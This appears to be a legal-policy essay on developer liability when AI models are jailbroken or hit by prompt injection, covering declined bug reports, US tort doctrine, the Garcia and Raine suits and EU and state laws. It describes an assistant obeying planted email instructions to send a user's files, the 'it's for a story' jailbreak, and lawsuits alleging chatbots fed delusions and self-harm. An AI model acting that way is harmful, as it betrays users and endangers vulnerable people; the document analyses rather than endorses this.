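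The model may also have influenced the user. The article discusses a man who spent months making another man believe he was losing his mind, then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The victim knew what he was drinking, but an English court still upheld the conviction for his death. No developer intends anything like this, so the blame isn't comparable. But if a long conversation with a model deepened a user's despair, the model did more than supply information to someone who had already decided. The developer then can't rely on the user's choice as it could on the choice of the extortionist, who had his motive from the start.

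A user attacked through a prompt injection hasn't misused the model. She may only have asked her assistant to summarise her email before it sent her files to a stranger. The attacker chose freely, as the extortionist did, but most of the developer's other arguments against responsibility are weaker here. A criminal can't get the same help from a competitor's model, because that model doesn't have access to her mailbox. The developer can also often prevent the damage by restricting what the assistant may do, even if it can't stop the model from following the attacker's instructions.

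If the developer knew of the attack from a report and didn't warn the user who was harmed, it can't reply that she accepted the risk when she connected her email. It then has a strong duty to prevent further attacks and help her undo the damage, because she was using the product as intended.

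## What the law requires when misuse is foreseeable

A developer can be morally responsible for a harm without being legally liable for it. If the hospital hit by the extortionist's ransomware sued the developer, it would have to bring one of a few legal claims, each with its own test. In the United States, these tests come mostly from state court decisions. No American court seems to have decided a case in which someone injured a stranger using a jailbreak that had already been reported to the developer, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about things like apartment buildings and swimming pools.

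### Negligence and other people's crimes

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of reasonable care, fails to take that care and so causes an injury. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking precautions, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. A declined report mainly affects P. A developer can plausibly say it had no reason to expect an attack that nobody had described. Once it has reproduced a jailbreak, its internal messages show what it knew and when. They may also reveal B. If an engineer estimated that a repair would take two days, the company can't easily tell a jury that a repair was impractical.

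The extortionist's crime doesn't necessarily protect the developer from liability. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, someone who acts carelessly can still be liable for harm from a later crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the act careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building, and the tenants couldn't secure the hallways themselves.

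But landlords owe their tenants special protection, and the hospital had no relationship with the developer. American courts don't generally require anyone to protect strangers from criminals, unless the defendant's own actions created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after the disc jockey killed another driver by forcing his car off the road. A court could rule either way in the hospital's case. The hospital would argue that the developer's own computers generated the ransomware. The developer would answer that it never encouraged anyone to attack a hospital, whereas the station had encouraged the race.

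A company that knows criminals use its service is not always liable for what they do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by doing too little to remove Islamic State, which they knew was using their sites. The Court reasoned that aiding an attack requires conscious participation beyond mere negligence, and that the link between the websites and the attack was remote. A model that writes the ransomware used in an attack is much more closely connected to the harm.

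The hospital would also have to prove that the developer's refusal to fix the reported flaw caused its harm. If the extortionist used a technique that the fix wouldn't have stopped, the refusal made no difference. The developer's chat logs may be the only evidence of which technique the extortionist used.

### Design defects and flaws with no better design

Product liability claims focus more on the product than on the company's conduct. Under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without that alternative. For instance, someone who loses a finger to a saw may have to show that a guard would have prevented the injury while leaving the saw usable.

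People who report flaws sometimes suggest a safer alternative. LayerX argued that Claude should get the user's explicit agreement before passing calendar data to a program that runs code, and Trend Micro explained how to fix the SQLite server. A competitor's product can also show that a safer design was feasible. A lawyer suing over a Grok jailbreak would tell the jury that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceXAI could reply that its competitors' filters block too many legitimate requests.

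A design claim is weaker if the flaw has no fix. No existing model ignores every planted instruction, so the plaintiff can't point to one as a safer design. The plaintiff could instead propose the same assistant without the ability to send email. The developer would reply that this is a different product, and courts are often receptive to that argument. For example, someone injured in a convertible would have difficulty arguing that it should have had a steel roof.

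California's rules are more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The lack of a safer design helps the manufacturer but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

A plaintiff can also claim that the company should not have released the product at all, or not to everyone. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man was hurt diving into a shallow pool with a slippery vinyl bottom. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the pool defective even if nobody knew how to make a better bottom. The state's legislature restricted this kind of claim four years later, and courts elsewhere rarely condemn a whole type of product. But a plaintiff suing an AI developer could argue just that the company should have limited who got the model. Anthropic's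 release of Mythos 5 to selected partners shows that a developer can do this with a risky model.

### Failure to warn

A seller must also give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks. A developer can warn people about a flaw even if it can't fix it, so the lack of a fix is not a defence to a claim for failure to warn.

Under the Restatement (Third), a seller that learns of a substantial danger may have to warn customers even after the sale, if it can identify them and they can act on the warning. A company that sold lawnmowers for cash may not know who owns them, but the developer of an online assistant can usually put a message on every user's screen. A report that the developer declined to fix establishes the date from which it could have warned them.

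The warning has to be specific enough to act on, like OpenAI's advice to keep the Atlas agent logged out of accounts. A general notice that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't be enough.

Warnings do little to protect strangers from jailbreaks. A hospital told that a model can write ransomware already knows that ransomware exists. A failure-to-warn claim is therefore strongest for prompt injections, where the victim is the developer's own customer.

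| Claim | What a declined report can help prove | If the flaw has no fix |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer knew of the danger and chose not to act | The plaintiff has to show that the developer should have limited the product or monitored its use |
| Design defect | A repair was available, if the finder proposed one | The claim is weaker, unless a more limited product counts as an alternative |
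| Failure to warn | The date from which the developer could have warned people | The claim is unaffected |
| Wrongful release | The developer kept supplying the product after learning of the danger | The claim may be stronger, because the developer couldn't expect a repair to remove the danger |

### *Garcia*: whether a chatbot is a product

Courts developed product liability for physical goods, so AI companies can argue that it doesn't apply to a chatbot. The best-known American ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024.

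Garcia alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safety measures and failed to respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders. Google said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had no role in designing or managing its model (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech.

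In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a lack of age checks, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge ruling on a motion like this assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or caused the boy's death.

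No jury decided those questions. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, on terms that were not immediately available. In October, Character.AI entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, quotes the company blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

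Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but plaintiffs can cite it. Her distinction between the app and the ideas in it would help a plaintiff who complains about a missing permission prompt, since such prompts are clearly part of the app. It is less clear how the distinction applies to a jailbreak, because the harmful answer consists of ideas but the safeguard that should have blocked it is part of the product.

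### *Raine*: the defence that the user misused the service

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT was a defective product that gave their son detailed information about suicide methods, and that the company had failed to warn them of known dangers.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It said that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It also argued that he had got around its safeguards, which the terms forbid, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. According to OpenAI, he told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began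 years before he used it.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him the idea of saying such questions were for a story. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

These are the two sides' accounts, and no court appears to have ruled yet on which is right. Under California law, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury may still reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault.

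Pretending that a question is for a story is one of the oldest ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A developer that has declined reports of this technique would struggle to call it unforeseeable. Its terms of use may also count against it, because a company doesn't usually forbid something it never expected anyone to do. OpenAI has a better argument on causation, since a jury could find the misuse foreseeable and still doubt that ChatGPT caused the death.

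Another group of suits involves a victim who wasn't the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. On 13 April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled only that the two suits were different enough to run at the same time. Adams's case is closer to the hospital's because she never chose to rely on the chatbot. But her estate says ChatGPT helped create the killer's motive, whereas the extortionist already had one.

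In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the other two plaintiffs say months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis.

### The EU's AI Act

European law relies more on written duties. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to assess the risks of such misuse and reduce them until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They will also have to tell the companies using the system about foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. These duties do not apply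 yet, and they will not cover most general chatbots.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computational operations, a threshold that the leading commercial models exceed. The developer of such a model must test it against attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

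The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" doesn't appear in the article that imposes these duties, but according to the Act's preamble, misuse affects systemic risk. A developer that reproduced a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons and closed the report without assessing it would struggle to show that it had met these duties. Closing a report that a chatbot can swear would not create this problem, and even the theft of one user's files is probably too small to count as a systemic risk.

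The Act applies to hosted models, since its preamble lists online interfaces among the ways of putting a model on the market. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't give victims a claim for compensation.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Victims may get compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires member states to treat software as a product, including software used over the internet, so hosted models are covered. An older model could also be covered if its developer substantially modifies it after that date.

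A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. That might cover a teenager who gets past a safeguard with a story, but probably not an extortionist.

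The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so developers will probably argue that a dangerous answer is only information. Claimants will reply that the defect is in the software that failed to block it. This distinction is close to the one Judge Conway made between an app and the ideas expressed in it.

A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence doesn't cover a defect that could be discovered but that nobody knew how to repair. A developer that has received a report and reproduced the flaw can hardly claim it was undiscoverable. The relevant period also includes the time the product is under the manufacturer's control, which for a hosted model lasts as long as the developer runs it. A developer could still argue that people aren't entitled to expect a level of safety that no product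 can provide.

If a defect and an outsider's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. This would help someone whose assistant obeyed a planted email. But only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to most property that they don't use exclusively for work. They can also claim for lost or corrupted data, but only if they don't use it for work at all. The hospital's injured patients could claim if they proved a defect, but the hospital couldn't recover the cost of replacing its computers.

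### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how to reduce the risk.

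A researcher's report doesn't trigger this duty, because a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone else's system without permission. But a developer that declines the report still has the duty if an attack follows. If criminals began using the calendar attack, for example, Anthropic would probably have to notify the authorities and users even though it considers the flaw outside its threat model. A jailbreak fits the definition less well, because the attacker is using an account the developer gave him.

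From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must put products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where relevant to the product's risks. They must also deal with new vulnerabilities without delay. Read literally, the first requirement could be a problem for every assistant that reads email, because prompt injection is known, exploitable and has no complete fix. The Act ties these requirements to an assessment of the product's risks, so regulators may accept strict limits on what the assistant can do, but they are unlikely to accept the lack of a fix as a sufficient defence by itself.

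The Act only partly covers hosted models. It includes remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for designing that processing. This probably covers the model behind a desktop app or browser from the same company, but a chatbot available only as a website generally falls outside the Act.

| EU law | Does it cover hosted models? | What a declined report could affect |
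|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes | Whether the developer assessed and mitigated a systemic risk |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Whether the developer can say the defect was undiscoverable |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only as part of a covered product, such as an app | Whether the product has a known exploitable vulnerability |

### Grok and the regulators

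Regulators can act even if no victim sues. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Many users got these images without a jailbreak.

The misuse was easy to foresee. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, and in August 2025 consumer groups had asked American authorities to investigate an earlier Grok image tool. Within weeks of the scandal, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general ordered its developer to stop producing the images, and the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X. On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding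 Grok's features to the site.

The authorities didn't treat the users' choices as a reason not to investigate the company, though opening an investigation is not a finding that it broke the law. The company restricted the image features during January, which would make it hard to argue that it couldn't have acted earlier.

The Commission and Ofcom relied on laws about online platforms, which applied because Grok was part of X. A chatbot with no social network attached might not come under the same rules. Sexual images of real people are also an easier case than most jailbreaks, because blocking them has very little effect on legitimate users.

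### Whether liability encourages developers to ignore reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may leave jailbreak reports unanswered for fear of lawsuits. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". On this view, a developer is safer if it never acknowledges a report.

The evidence cited to show that developers ignore reports because of liability is weak. OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill to limit liability shows that the company cares about liability, but not that it ignores reports for that reason. The report to SpaceXAI could just as easily have gone unanswered because too few staff were handling reports.

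The incentive is still plausible, and a simple calculation shows when it would matter. Suppose an attack using a reported jailbreak would lead to a $50 million claim. The chance of an attack is 10% if the developer does nothing and 1% if it fixes the flaw. The victim has a 40% chance of winning with proof that the developer knew, and a 10% chance without it. If the developer ignores the report, the finder's own evidence still has a 50% chance of coming out, so the victim's overall chance of winning is 25%.

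| What the developer does | Chance of an attack | Chance the victim wins | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the report | 10% | 25% | $1.25 million |
| Records it and declines | 10% | 40% | $2 million |
| Records it and repairs the flaw | 1% | 40% | $0.2 million |

With these invented numbers, liability makes recording the report and repairing the flaw the cheapest choice if the repair costs less than $1.05 million. But if the developer can't or won't repair the flaw, ignoring the report costs $750,000 less than an honest refusal. The perverse incentive to ignore reports is therefore strongest for flaws that will not be fixed.

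The advantage of ignoring a report depends on the chance that nobody can prove the developer received it. If the finder keeps a copy and is certain to produce it, the victim's chance of winning is 40% whether or not the developer ignores the report, so ignoring it saves the developer nothing. Sending a copy to an outside body such as CERT/CC has the same effect. A confidentiality agreement that stops the finder from talking publicly may make receipt harder to prove, although a court can usually order the finder to give evidence.

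The law also limits how much a company can benefit from not knowing about misuse. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can rely on what the company should have known, and a jury that thinks the company deliberately avoided finding out may award punitive damages. Under the EU's new directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

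Good records can also help the developer. A dated assessment showing that a fix would have blocked a million legitimate requests a day is evidence that the company took reasonable care. It could lower the victim's chance of winning to well below 40%, perhaps below what it would be if the company had ignored the report.

Liability also works as an incentive only if the company can pay. A developer close to insolvency has little reason to spend money now to avoid a judgment it could never pay. Character.AI went bankrupt, though lawsuits may not have been the only cause, since it also had other money problems.

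### The Illinois bill to limit liability

SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have protected developers from lawsuits over the worst harms. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

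A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

It could satisfy the publishing conditions in other ways, for example by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

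The bill would not have affected the hospital's case, because a human extortionist directed the attack and used none of the listed weapons. It could have applied if someone had used a jailbreak to make a nerve agent. Strangely, it would then have protected the developer only if the attack killed or injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage.

A developer could have lost this protection by declining a report. If it had reproduced a jailbreak for chemical weapons and left it unfixed without good reason, the victims could have argued that the developer was reckless. But they would have had to prove recklessness, while an ordinary lawsuit requires only negligence. The condition about following the protocol also applied only until the model's release, and most outside reports arrive after that.

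Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the requirements a "very low" bar and thought the bill unlikely to pass. Anthropic lobbied against it. Cutinello, who covered a state Senate hearing, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. However, *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Senate in May 2026 that it did "not support the liability safe harbor". The company said it had backed the bill for other reasons and that people had misread its silence on liability as support.

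Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) never left the Senate and went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year to check that they meet the bill's safety requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315.

Another Illinois proposal, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would by contrast let people sue AI developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. A company that materially changed a developer's system would be liable as if it had developed the system itself. The law would settle for Illinois whether AI systems count as products, which *Garcia* left open.

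### California's law on outside verification

California's SB 813 began as another attempt to link safety checks to protection from lawsuits. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* indicates that the early version might have protected developers of certified models through a legal presumption in their favour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the July 2026 version would still have created a state commission to write safety standards. The law that the governor signed on 9 September includes neither the presumption nor the commission.

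The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor can charge a developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and under the text, no developer has to undergo an audit.

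In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore show a jury that it passed, and the victim can reply that the audit didn't cover what went wrong. If the last audit was in January, it shows little about whether the developer was right to decline a jailbreak report made in March. An auditor could make the evidence more useful by checking how the developer handles reports, including a sample of those it declined, but the law doesn't require this.
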